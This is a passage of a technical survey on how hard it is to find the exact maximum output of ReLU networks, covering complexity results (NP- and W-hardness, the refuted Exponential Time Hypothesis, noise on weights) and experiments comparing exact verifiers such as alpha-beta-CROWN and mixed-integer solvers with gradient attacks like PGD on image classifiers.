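The O means "at most a constant times", where the constant may depend on ℓ and d but not on n. The formula follows from the classical limit of O(n^d) on the number of pieces into which n hyperplanes can divide d-dimensional space. Each hidden layer can cut every existing region into that many pieces, so the exponent grows by d with each layer. For one hidden layer of 100 units, the classical limit is 5,051 regions with two inputs, 79 million with five and 19 trillion with ten.

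Froese and colleagues list the regions layer by layer, much as the nested traversal does, and solve a linear program in each. The total time is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in N, the number of bits needed to write down the problem. Exact search therefore takes polynomial time when the depth and number of inputs are fixed.

Both conditions matter. Froese and colleagues prove that if the depth can grow, finding the maximum is NP-hard even with a single input. In their network, the digits of the input encode a series of choices. For example, 407 could encode the choices 4, 0 and 7. Each of the first hidden layers extracts one digit, and the later layers check whether the choices solve the encoded problem.

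### Hardness in the number of inputs

An algorithm that runs in polynomial time for every fixed d can still be very slow, because d is in the exponent of n. A running time of f(d)·N^c, where c is a constant and f may grow very fast, would be much better. With 1,000 units and ten inputs, for example, 2^d·n² is about a billion, while n^d is 10^30. A problem that can be solved in time f(d)·N^c is called fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in d. Some questions about ReLU networks are FPT in d, including whether a network with one hidden layer ever maps two different inputs to the same hidden-unit outputs.

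Froese and colleagues show that finding the maximum is probably not. They start from a version of the Clique problem in which each node of a graph has one of k colours, and the task is to find one node of each colour so that all the chosen nodes are joined to each other. They turn the graph into a network with one hidden layer and only k inputs, however many nodes the graph has.

Each node gets a number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. Suppose there are two colours, with red nodes numbered 1 and 2 and blue nodes numbered 4 and 8, and edges joining 1 to 8 and 2 to 4. The first input selects a red node and the second a blue one. Three ReLUs can make a narrow peak of height 1, and the network adds up three sets of peaks:

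- at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2, for the red nodes
- at x₂ = 4 and x₂ = 8, for the blue nodes
- at x₁ + x₂ = 9 and x₁ + x₂ = 6, for the edges

The output is 3 at (1, 8) but 2 at (1, 4), where there is no edge. With k colours, the maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists. Otherwise at least one node or edge term is zero at every input, so the maximum is at least 1 lower. The peaks are narrow enough that fractional inputs don't raise the maximum.

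Clique is the standard hard problem for the class W[1]. The classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on contain problems about choosing k items, and each class includes the one before. In the formal definition, the items are inputs to a logic circuit, and we must switch on exactly k of them to make the circuit's output true. The number in brackets is the maximum number of gates with three or more inputs allowed on any path from an input to the output.

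Froese and colleagues prove that the search is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to d for ℓ-layer networks, so it is W[1]-hard with one hidden layer and W[2]-hard with two. An algorithm with running time f(d)·N^c for ℓ-layer networks would therefore give a similar algorithm for every problem in W[ℓ−1]. Computer scientists generally believe that even W[1] contains problems with no such algorithm, an assumption written FPT ≠ W[1].

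Approximating the maximum is just as hard. If we subtract 2 from the output in the two-colour example, the maximum is 1 when a red and a blue node are joined and at most 0 when none are. An approximation within any factor must distinguish these two cases. The same construction works for any number of colours, so approximation within any factor is NP-hard and W[ℓ−1]-hard. It is therefore hard even to tell whether a classifier's margin can become positive. The argument needs the subtraction, because approximation can be easy without it. For example, random 0/1 inputs to the Max-Cut network cut half of the edges on average, which is within a factor of 2 of the maximum.

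### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also call enumerating the regions "essentially optimal". They prove that no algorithm runs in time f(d)·N^o(d), where o(d) means any exponent that grows more slowly than d, such as √d. But this does not rule out a running time of n^(d/2), and they list as an open question whether n^(cd) is possible for some c below 1.

Unlike the W-hardness results, this lower bound assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is about the 3-SAT problem. The problem is to decide whether v true/false variables can be assigned values that satisfy every clause in a list. Each clause gives a value for each of three variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has its given value. Trying all assignments takes about 2^v steps, and under ETH every algorithm needs at least 2^(cv) steps for some constant c above zero.

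In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted ETH, with computer-checked proofs. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a polynomial factor, is

2^(O(v·log log v/√log v))

For large enough v, this exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of v. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also describes an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than v. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass later published an 18-page elementary proof.

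The refutation makes no difference to practical computation. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithm saves time over trying every assignment. The version with the best running time still tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, whereas the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms.

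The lower bound is now unsupported, although nobody has shown it to be false. Its proof used a chain of reductions to show that a fast enough search for a network's maximum would give a fast algorithm for Clique, which would give an algorithm for 3-SAT faster than ETH allows. The reductions are still correct, but a fast algorithm for 3-SAT no longer contradicts anything. The reductions also don't apply in the opposite direction, so the new 3-SAT algorithms don't automatically speed up Clique or exact search.

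Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. For example, he notes that the new algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

The other two results rest on assumptions that remain open:

| Result for exact search | Assumption | Status of the assumption |
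|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP | Open |
| No algorithm in time f(d)·N^c | FPT ≠ W[1] | Open |
| No algorithm in time f(d)·N^o(d) | ETH | Refuted |

ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so the refutation of ETH removes one argument for FPT ≠ W[1]. Researchers had asked whether the converse also holds (Molter 2026, *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*). If it does, FPT ≠ W[1] is also false, but nobody has proved the converse. The W-hardness proof does not use ETH, because it is a direct reduction from Clique and similar problems.

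A new assumption could restore the lost bound. Szeider hypothesizes that, in a graph whose nodes form a k × k grid, finding a clique with one node from each row takes time 2^(ck log k) for some constant c > 0, roughly as long as trying every choice. Molter reports that this would again rule out algorithms that solve Clique in time f(k)·n^o(k), and the bound for networks would follow by the same reduction as before. But Szeider proposed the hypothesis in response to the refutation, so researchers have had little time to try to disprove it.

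The Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older assumption from 1990, gives a slightly different bound. It rules out algorithms that solve 3-SAT in time 2^(v^c) for any constant c < 1, and the new algorithms are not fast enough to refute it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many bounds based on ETH survive under this hypothesis with a small loss in the exponent. Their theorem applies to exact search because Soltanalian translates any 3-SAT formula into a network with one input per variable. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, therefore, no exact search can run in time 2^(d^c) multiplied by a polynomial in N, for any constant c < 1.

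### Random noise on the weights

The two ReLUs for each edge of the Max-Cut network switch at exactly the same inputs, which almost never happens with random weights. If hard networks depend on such coincidences, adding a little noise to the weights might make them easy. The simplex method for linear programs, for example, can take exponential time on specially constructed problems, but its expected time becomes polynomial after small random changes to the numbers in them.

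Soltanalian proves that exact verification, which decides whether the output ever exceeds a given threshold, can remain hard even when small random noise is added to the network's parameters. An adversary first chooses a network with all weights and biases between −1 and 1. Independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, is then added to each weight and bias. Assuming that NP is not contained in BPP, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every network the adversary might choose. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. The same assumption rules out a polynomial-time attack with random starts that reliably finds the maximum on every network.

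The proof uses the 3-SAT network, which has four ReLUs for each clause. The network's maximum output over the unit box is one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. By an earlier theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. For a formula with m clauses, the maximum is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.3m if it is of the second kind. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of about 0.017m on each side.

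The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but more slowly. On average, it changes the output by no more than about 0.009m at any input. The chance that it moves the maximum across the threshold is at most e^(−m/8), or about 0.03% for 64 clauses. A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore almost always give the right answer for the original formula.

This argument works only if the margin grows with the network. Soltanalian tested it on networks of up to 128 blocks, each with 32 ReLUs. When every block contributed to the margin, the noise level at which the proof's bound held half the time stayed at about 0.0011, however many blocks there were. When only one block contributed, that noise level fell from 0.0012 for a single block to 0.0000085 for 128. Some hard networks may therefore be fragile, though others are not.

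This also limits what we can conclude from results that hold for almost all weights, such as Gaines and Bi's bound on the average number of neighbouring regions. Random weights remove duplicate boundaries and other awkward cases, but exact search can be hard even without those cases. The theorem does not show that a randomly chosen network is hard to verify, because the adversary designs the network before the noise is added. It also doesn't cover much larger noise.

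### Trained networks and small perturbation sets

These theorems show that every fast method fails on some networks. The proofs construct those networks from puzzles instead of training them on data. The theorems don't show how common such networks are, or how long a search will take on a particular classifier with 1,000 units.

Training might produce networks with structure that makes exact search easier. Soltanalian notes that his theorem doesn't rule out fast algorithms for networks that training has given large margins, or for networks with few unstable units. But no one has established that trained networks have enough of this structure. Froese and colleagues point out that small, sparse weights are not enough, because their networks with one hidden layer already have them. They say it is unclear which natural assumptions would keep the number of regions small, or whether networks trained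 on real data would satisfy them.

Exact search can also be hard when the perturbation set is small. Suppose the original input to the Max-Cut network is 0.5 in every coordinate, and each coordinate can change by at most ε. The maximum is then 2ε times the size of the largest cut, so the problem is equally hard for every ε. Around a different input, the same network can be easy to maximize. For the triangle with x₀ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) and ε = 0.1, x₁ < x₂ < x₃ throughout the box, so no unit is unstable. The output is therefore 2(x₃ − x₁), which has a maximum of 1.6.

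The number of unstable units, u, explains the difference. These units allow at most 2^u activation patterns, so exact search is fixed-parameter tractable in u. The theory cannot predict how many of those patterns pruning will rule out on a trained network.

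## Experiments on the size of network exact search can handle

Researchers measure how large a network exact search can handle by timing it on trained networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool answered 94% of the questions in the main track, with an average time limit of 141 seconds. Some questions concerned image classifiers with millions of parameters. But all the questions were yes-or-no, such as whether any input in a box changes the label. There is much less evidence about finding a true maximum, which is harder.

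### Region traversal in 2021

Xu and colleagues tested region traversal with a Python program using SciPy's linear-program solver. They do not state the hardware or a time limit, and they show running times only in plots, so the number of regions visited is a more useful measure than running time.

Xu and colleagues first tested the search on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, the prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex had analysed in 2017. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50. Its five outputs score the possible turn advisories. They checked three of the original safety properties, each of which restricts how the scores may rank for a given set of inputs. For properties 3 and 4, the search identified each violating network in the first region it visited for that network. For property 2, they report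 that the search can identify most of the violating networks after visiting 10,000 regions.

The second test used a digit classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20 units, and 10 outputs, trained without a method for robustness. Xu and colleagues chose 50 test images, five of each digit, and let every pixel change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search found adversarial examples for 11 of the 50 images. With a limit of 0.05, many images had an adversarial example in their own linear region, but some searches visited more than 10,000 regions before finding one. Each region has up to 60 neighbours to test, so a search can require solving hundreds of thousands of linear programs for a network with only 60 hidden units.

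Both tests stopped at the first violation. Finding the output range requires searching all the remaining regions too, so these counts understate the work required when a violation exists.

### Mixed-integer programming in the late 2010s

Tjeng and colleagues handled much larger networks with mixed-integer programming. They used 8 virtual CPUs at 2.2 GHz, 8 GB of memory and the commercial solver Gurobi, and stopped the solver after 1,200 seconds per image. To find out which parts of their method mattered, they removed one part at a time. The test network was a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, and every pixel could change by up to 0.1. All times are averages per image:

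| Part removed | Computing bounds | Solving | Total | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 0% |
| Progressive bound tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 0% |
| Restricted input domain | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 0.47% |
| Asymmetric bounds | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 3% |

The full method spends almost all its time computing bounds, after which the solver has very little work left. Without progressive tightening, the total time roughly doubles.

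The restricted input domain is the perturbation set around the image. For the third row, Tjeng and colleagues instead computed each unit's limits over all valid images. They could reuse these limits for every test image after an initial calculation of about an hour, which the table excludes. But the limits were so wide that the solver took about 700 times as long.

In the last row, they replaced each unit's separate limits with the symmetric −M and M of earlier encodings, which made the whole process about 1,300 times slower. One likely reason is that the symmetric limits make even a stable unit look as if it could switch, which would also loosen the bounds on all later layers.

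The choice of solver mattered less. The average time rose from 3.5 seconds to 19 seconds with the free solver Cbc and to 36 seconds with GLPK, another free solver. GLPK also timed out on almost 4% of images.

### Unstable units and total size

Tjeng and colleagues measured the same kind of search on networks with 400 to 107,496 ReLUs. In the table, "PGD" marks networks trained on adversarial examples from PGD. "LP" and "SDP" mark networks trained to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The bound comes from a linear-programming relaxation for "LP" and a semidefinite relaxation (another kind of convex relaxation) for "SDP".

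| Network | Training | ε | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two hidden layers | PGD | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| Digits, one hidden layer | SDP | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 312 s |
| Digits, small convolutional | LP | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Digits, small convolutional | PGD | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Digits, large convolutional | LP | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
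| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | LP | 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | LP | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s |

Total size is a poor guide to running time. The large digit classifier has ten times as many ReLUs as the small one trained with PGD, but searching it takes a third as long. Among the five digit classifiers, average time has a rank correlation of 0.6 with the number of unstable units and close to zero with total size. Five networks are too few to establish a general rule, but the result agrees with the theory, in which only unstable units create extra cases.

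The number of unstable units doesn't fully explain the solve times either. The residual network has by far the most unstable units but one of the shorter times. For at least 95% of its images, the solver explored no more than three subproblems, because the bounds alone were nearly enough to determine the answer.

Tjeng and colleagues' best-known result on scale also comes from this network. The solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of images. However, the network was far from a useful classifier. It misclassified 72.93% of the test images before any perturbation, and those images need no search. Among the images it classified correctly, the solver left about 1.1% undecided, which is still low.

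The averages also hide large differences between images. For the small digit classifier trained with PGD, the median search explored no subproblems, but 5% of searches explored more than 3,500 and the longest explored 50,360. The time limit cuts off the slowest cases, so some averages are too low. For the SDP network, 16% of images timed out, and these account for almost two thirds of the 312-second average.

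### How training changes the search time

The two small convolutional digit classifiers have the same architecture and differ only in training, one with PGD and the other against the LP bound. The search took 39 times as long on the PGD-trained network, a difference that Tjeng and colleagues describe as two orders of magnitude. Training against the LP bound encourages tight bounds, and it left 121 unstable units, compared with 546 in the PGD-trained network.

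This benefit may apply only up to the perturbation size used in training. In the LP-trained network, which was trained at ε = 0.1, the number of possibly unstable units rises sharply once ε passes 0.102. Tjeng and colleagues therefore trained separate networks with the same architecture for larger perturbations. Average search times stayed between 3.5 and 7.3 seconds from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.4, but the error rate on unperturbed images rose from 1.9% to 26%.

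Small changes to a network after training can also speed up the search. Many weights in the SDP network were close to zero, so Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero, then rescaled the others. The average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the share of timeouts from 16% to 3%, while the error rate on unperturbed images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The search results are exact only for the modified network.

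A much more recent experiment shows that training still has a large effect. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six convolutional image classifiers with a current method for making networks provably robust. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. As Ladner and colleagues report, 2,994 of the 60,000 searches timed out. The rates for the four CIFAR-10 networks were:

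| Network | ε | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 1.3% |

The networks trained for the larger perturbation were easier to search, and making them wider had almost no effect on the timeout rate. Their lower accuracy explains part of the difference, since misclassified images need no search. But even among correctly classified images, the timeout rate was about 2% at 8/255, compared with 8% and 17% at 2/255.

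### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The best evidence on current tools comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A tool must either prove that no input in the set produces an output that meets the condition or return an input that does. A benchmark is a group of related instances. Its proposer sets the time limits, which normally total no more than six hours. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing.

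The organisers run all the tools themselves on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Teams can choose 64 virtual CPUs without a GPU, or fewer virtual CPUs with a GPU. α,β-CROWN ran on 32 virtual CPUs and an Nvidia A10G GPU with 24 GB of memory in both years.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that eight teams entered, one of which withdrew during the evaluation. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the participants, and the extended track had 9. α,β-CROWN won, followed by NeuralSAT, which combines bounds with a SAT-style search, and PyRAT, which propagates sets of possible values through the network.

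The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and PyRAT third with 2,679. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

The results varied widely between benchmarks. These are the best results by any tool on five of them, with time limits averaged over each benchmark:

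| Benchmark | Networks | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 ReLUs, 5 inputs | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | Convolutional, 60,000–262,000 parameters | 348 s | 62 of 62 |
| CORA | Seven hidden layers of 250 ReLUs | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual, 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Challenging certified training | Six convolutional networks from Kaulen's experiment | 360 s | 38 of 60 |

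On ACAS Xu, the original searches in 2017 took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every instance, taking under two minutes on each. Even nnenum, which used only CPUs, solved 183. Better hardware explains part of this gain.

The results of one entry, SuperSimple, show roughly how much of this requires branch and bound. SuperSimple runs a PGD attack, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, without ever splitting a unit. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Part of the gap is because SuperSimple competed in only 17 of the benchmarks.

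### Yes-or-no questions and true maxima

Checking whether a network's output can exceed a given threshold can be easy even when finding the true maximum is hard. In the two-input example network, the PGD attack answers this question for every threshold below 4, and the first upper bound answers it for every threshold above 8.5. To find the maximum of 4.5, a search must rule out every higher value, including those only slightly above 4.5, which rough bounds can't rule out.

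Repeated yes-or-no questions lead to the same difficulty. Narrowing the interval from 4 to 8.5 down to a width of 0.001 takes 13 questions if each halves it. The thresholds approach the true maximum, so the last questions tend to be the hardest. A time limit that is more than enough for one question may be far too short for all 13.

TLL Verify Bench is the competition's benchmark closest to an output-range problem. Each network has two inputs and one output, and the tool must decide whether the output can pass a randomly chosen threshold for some input in a square. The proposer, James Ferlez, sampled outputs from each network so that the threshold was about equally likely to fall inside or outside the output range. Many of these thresholds will be well away from the ends of the range, so a tool can solve those instances without finding either end.

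Tjeng and colleagues' timings for networks with up to 107,496 ReLUs also come from yes-or-no questions. When they calculated exact minimum distortions, which also requires finding a true optimum, they used digit classifiers with two or three hidden layers of 20 units and ran every search to completion. The difference in size can't be attributed to the type of question alone, because the small networks had ordinary training and the large ones were trained for robustness.

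### What the competition results depend on

The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost and check the counterexamples, so the competition is good evidence about which tools solve more of these instances. It is weaker evidence about how large a network exact search can handle, because that depends on which instances people choose.

On Kaulen's networks, α,β-CROWN decided 95% of all the searches in his original experiment but 63% of the competition instances he drew from it. Only the 95% figure describes a typical test image, because he deliberately chose more of the slow searches for the competition, including three per network that had timed out at 1,000 seconds, and the competition's time limit was shorter.

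Other proposers filter their benchmarks too. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that basic CROWN bounds can verify, so its 80% success rate understates how often a tool would succeed on ordinary images. The Relusplitter benchmark makes existing networks harder to verify by adding unstable units without changing the function they compute. However, almost a third of the regular instances in 2026 came from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with only 128 ReLUs each, so the overall figure of 94% depends heavily on very small networks.

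The scores also don't measure the share of instances solved. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points, and the other tools are scored relative to it. α,β-CROWN's total of 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 therefore means that it was at or near the top on almost every benchmark. On Kaulen's benchmark, it received the full 100 points for solving 63% of the instances.

Teams can also tune their tools. In 2025 they had to fix their settings before the organisers released the final test instances, but they already knew the benchmarks. NNV's developers say they adapt their approach to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose 7 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. A new user with a different network might get worse results. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions reduce tuning and include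 benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. For now, a change in the share of solved instances may reflect a change in the benchmarks rather than better tools.

An instance can be counted as solved without a proof. SobolBox samples many inputs, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports that a property holds if none of those outputs violates it. Its developer acknowledges that this is not a proof. The competition still credited SobolBox with verifying 115 ACAS Xu instances, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and no other tool produced a counterexample.

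## Exact search and gradient attacks on the same classifiers

A gradient attack can miss a ReLU network's largest output because the slope at a point describes only the linear region around it. The two-input network from earlier sections is small enough to check every starting point:

f(x) = 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂) + 3·max(0, −x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Suppose a run starts at a random point in the box from −1 to 1 and takes small steps in the direction of the gradient's sign. Its result depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂ at the start:

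| x₁ + x₂ at the start | Share of the box | Where the run ends | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 50% | (1, 1) | 4 |
| Between −0.5 and 0 | 22% | Where the slope is zero | 0 |
| Below −0.5 | 28% | (−1, −1) | 4.5 |

Half of the runs climb to the wrong corner and stay there, because every step back into the box lowers the output. Runs that start in the middle strip either start where the gradient is zero or move along the strip until they reach the flat region.

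Restarts help if a large enough share of the box leads to the maximum. If that share is p, k random starts find the maximum with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Here p is 0.28, so ten starts succeed 96% of the time. If p were 0.001, ten starts would succeed 1% of the time, and 1,000 starts 63% of the time.

Changing a classifier's decision is easier than finding the maximum, because any input past the decision boundary is enough. With the origin as the original input, if the decision flips when the output reaches 2, the minimum distortion is 0.5 and 78% of starts succeed, since both corners are past the boundary. If it flips at 4.25, the minimum distortion is 0.96 and only 28% succeed. We should therefore expect gradient attacks to miss most often on inputs whose minimum distortion is just below ε.

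With several classes, an attack can also fail because of the loss it uses. In the earlier three-class example, an attack on the usual loss stops at an input that the network still classifies correctly, while an attack on the second margin alone changes the prediction. Attacking each class separately avoids this kind of failure but takes more runs.

### Exact adversarial error of digit classifiers

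Tjeng and colleagues measured how often PGD misses an adversarial example that exists by running it and their mixed-integer solver on the same 10,000 MNIST test images. For the four small convolutional networks trained against the LP bound, one for each ε from 0.1 to 0.4, the solver determined whether each image had an adversarial example, so the exact adversarial error is known. The last column is calculated from the published percentages and covers only images the network classifies correctly before perturbation.

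| ε | Error without perturbation | Adversarial error, PGD | Adversarial error, exact | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 27 of 249 (11%) |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 114 of 645 (18%) |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 309 of 1,439 (21%) |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 976 of 2,285 (43%) |

The solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded, so the two error columns differ only by the images that PGD missed. At ε = 0.1, PGD missed one in nine of the images that had an adversarial example, though these misses are a very small share of all test images.

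PGD also missed vulnerable images under a different kind of training. On a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on PGD's own adversarial examples, PGD missed 71 of 572, or 12%.

Tjeng and colleagues then grouped the vulnerable images by minimum distortion. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small, and its success rate fell sharply as the minimum distortion approached ε. The two-input example showed the same pattern. Among images with the same minimum distortion, PGD also did worse on the networks trained for a larger ε. The rise from 11% to 43% therefore reflects both the larger perturbations and the different networks.

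### Was PGD given a fair chance?

These miss rates depend on how many steps and restarts PGD used. Tjeng and colleagues do not state either number for their adversarial error figures, and their minimum-distortion analysis used a single random start per image. More restarts would probably have found adversarial examples for some of the 976 images missed at ε = 0.4.

Restarts do not always solve the problem. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an 8 on which PGD failed with 200 steps and 10 random restarts at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search found a permitted perturbation that made the small convolutional network classify it as a 2. This is a single image chosen as an illustration, so it does not show how often such a fairly thorough attack fails.

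In the same paper, the difference between the verified error rate and PGD's error rate is only an upper limit on how often PGD missed an adversarial example. Gowal and colleagues gave a mixed-integer solver ten minutes per image and then tried a relaxation. If neither gave an answer, they counted the image as vulnerable, even though it may have had no adversarial example.

Gradient attacks have also improved since then. In 2020, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into an ensemble called AutoAttack, which adjusts its step sizes automatically and uses several losses. They ran it on more than 50 published defences, and in all but one case accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Many published evaluations had therefore missed adversarial examples because the attack they used was too weak, and a stronger attack could find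 such examples without exact search.

In 2023, Samuele Marro and Michele Lombardi compared a pool of heuristic attacks with exact solvers on small image classifiers. They found that the distance to the nearest adversarial example found by any attack in the pool was usually a close estimate of the true minimum distortion. This supports using several attacks when exact search is too slow, although the estimate for any single image is not guaranteed to be close.

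### How far attacks are from the nearest adversarial example

Carlini and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2017, with a single attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the nearest input that the network assigns to a chosen target class t. It uses gradient steps to minimise

d(x, x′) + c·g(x′)

where d is the distance from the original image and g measures how far the target class's score is behind the highest other score. Once the target class is ahead, g is zero and only the distance matters. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

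They attacked ten MNIST images, with each of the nine wrong digits as a target, which gave 90 searches per network and norm. The network had three hidden layers of 24 units and an accuracy of 97%. They also trained a second version on adversarial examples. For each target, they used the attack's result as the starting point for Reluplex, which searched for anything closer. These are the average distances for the searches that finished:

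| Network and norm | Searches finished | Carlini-Wagner | Exact minimum | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial training, L₁ | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

(The table leaves out L₁ for ordinary training because too few searches finished.)

On average, the attack came close to the exact minimum distance. Carlini and colleagues took this as support for Mądry and colleagues' view that gradient attacks are good enough to train against. But in many cases the exact minimum was 30% or 40% below the distance the attack found. For one image of a 9 and the adversarially trained network, it was between 21% and 47% lower, depending on the target.

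In the worst cases, the first gradient steps led away from the nearest adversarial example towards a more distant one. Gradient descent found the exact solution when started a short way along the line to it, but starting from a random nearby point made little difference. The attack also tended to do badly on several targets for the same image, so trying other targets doesn't reliably reveal the problem.

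A modest error in distance can still produce a wrong answer at a fixed ε. If the exact minimum is 12% below the distance that an attack finds, the attack misses every image whose minimum distortion is between 0.88ε and ε. The number of misses depends on how many images fall in that range. This helps explain why Carlini and colleagues found fairly small average errors while Tjeng and colleagues found high miss rates at large ε.

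The attack was more accurate when used to compare the two networks. On the 35 searches that finished for both under L∞, adversarial training raised the exact average distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The distances found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. Exact search was needed to prove the defence worked on these images, but the attack alone would have given almost the same estimate of the improvement.

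These comparisons are subject to selection bias because they include only searches that Reluplex could finish. For the network with ordinary training, this excludes more than half of the L∞ cases, where the attack's errors could be larger or smaller than in the cases included.

### Attacks that use regions and bounds

Some attacks use parts of exact search without proving that their results are optimal. In 2018, Croce and Hein described an attack that solves a convex problem inside a linear region, as region traversal does, but then moves to randomly chosen regions nearby. It found closer adversarial examples than the Carlini-Wagner attack in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%. The solution inside each region is exact, so step sizes don't matter, but an unvisited region may contain a closer adversarial example.

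Bounds can also help locate the largest output. In the two-input network, the upper bound from the triangle relaxation is highest at (−1, −1), and running the network once at that point finds the true maximum. A gradient attack finds it from only 28% of starting points.

The input that maximizes a loose upper bound can be far from the input that maximizes the network's output. For the one-input network on [0, 6], a poor choice of slopes gave the upper bound 9x, which is highest at x = 6, where the output is 4. Another choice gave 10 − x, which is highest at x = 0, where the output is 0. The true maximum output is 5, at x = 1. A practical attack therefore has to combine bounds with gradient steps or further splitting.

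In 2019, Shiqi Wang and colleagues used bounds over an area around the current input to choose starting points for gradient steps. On adversarially trained networks, their attack found on average 47% more violations than PGD. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes another attack, which works with a set of inputs at once. On the competition's sentence classifiers, it found counterexamples for 60.3% more instances than the fast gradient sign method within the first 50 iterations. The fast gradient sign method is a weak baseline, though, and PGD does much better on these networks.

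Branch and bound can be used as an attack if it doesn't have to prove its result. In 2022, Huan Zhang and colleagues built a version that drops all but the most promising branches at each level, even though the others might contain an adversarial example. In the two-input network, a search that splits unit 1 and keeps only the "off" half, which has the higher bound, still finds the maximum.

Their attack also collects near misses from low-compute gradient attacks, uses them to fix the states of some units, and searches over the states of the others. It found adversarial examples on hard images where existing gradient attacks had failed, and it was faster and more successful than attacks that used a general mixed-integer solver. As with PGD, an image may still be vulnerable even if the attack finds nothing.

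### How many counterexamples PGD finds in the competition

The 2026 verification competition offers a more recent comparison, because all 1,007 of SuperSimple's counterexamples come from PGD. On the benchmarks where SuperSimple has results, Ladner and colleagues report figures that add up to 1,087 for α,β-CROWN, so PGD alone found 93% as many, compared with 85% over all benchmarks:

| Benchmark | PGD alone | α,β-CROWN |
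|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 662 | 662 |
| CORA image classifiers | 126 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 35 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 |
| Malware classifiers | 29 | 29 |
| Challenging certified training | 11 | 11 |
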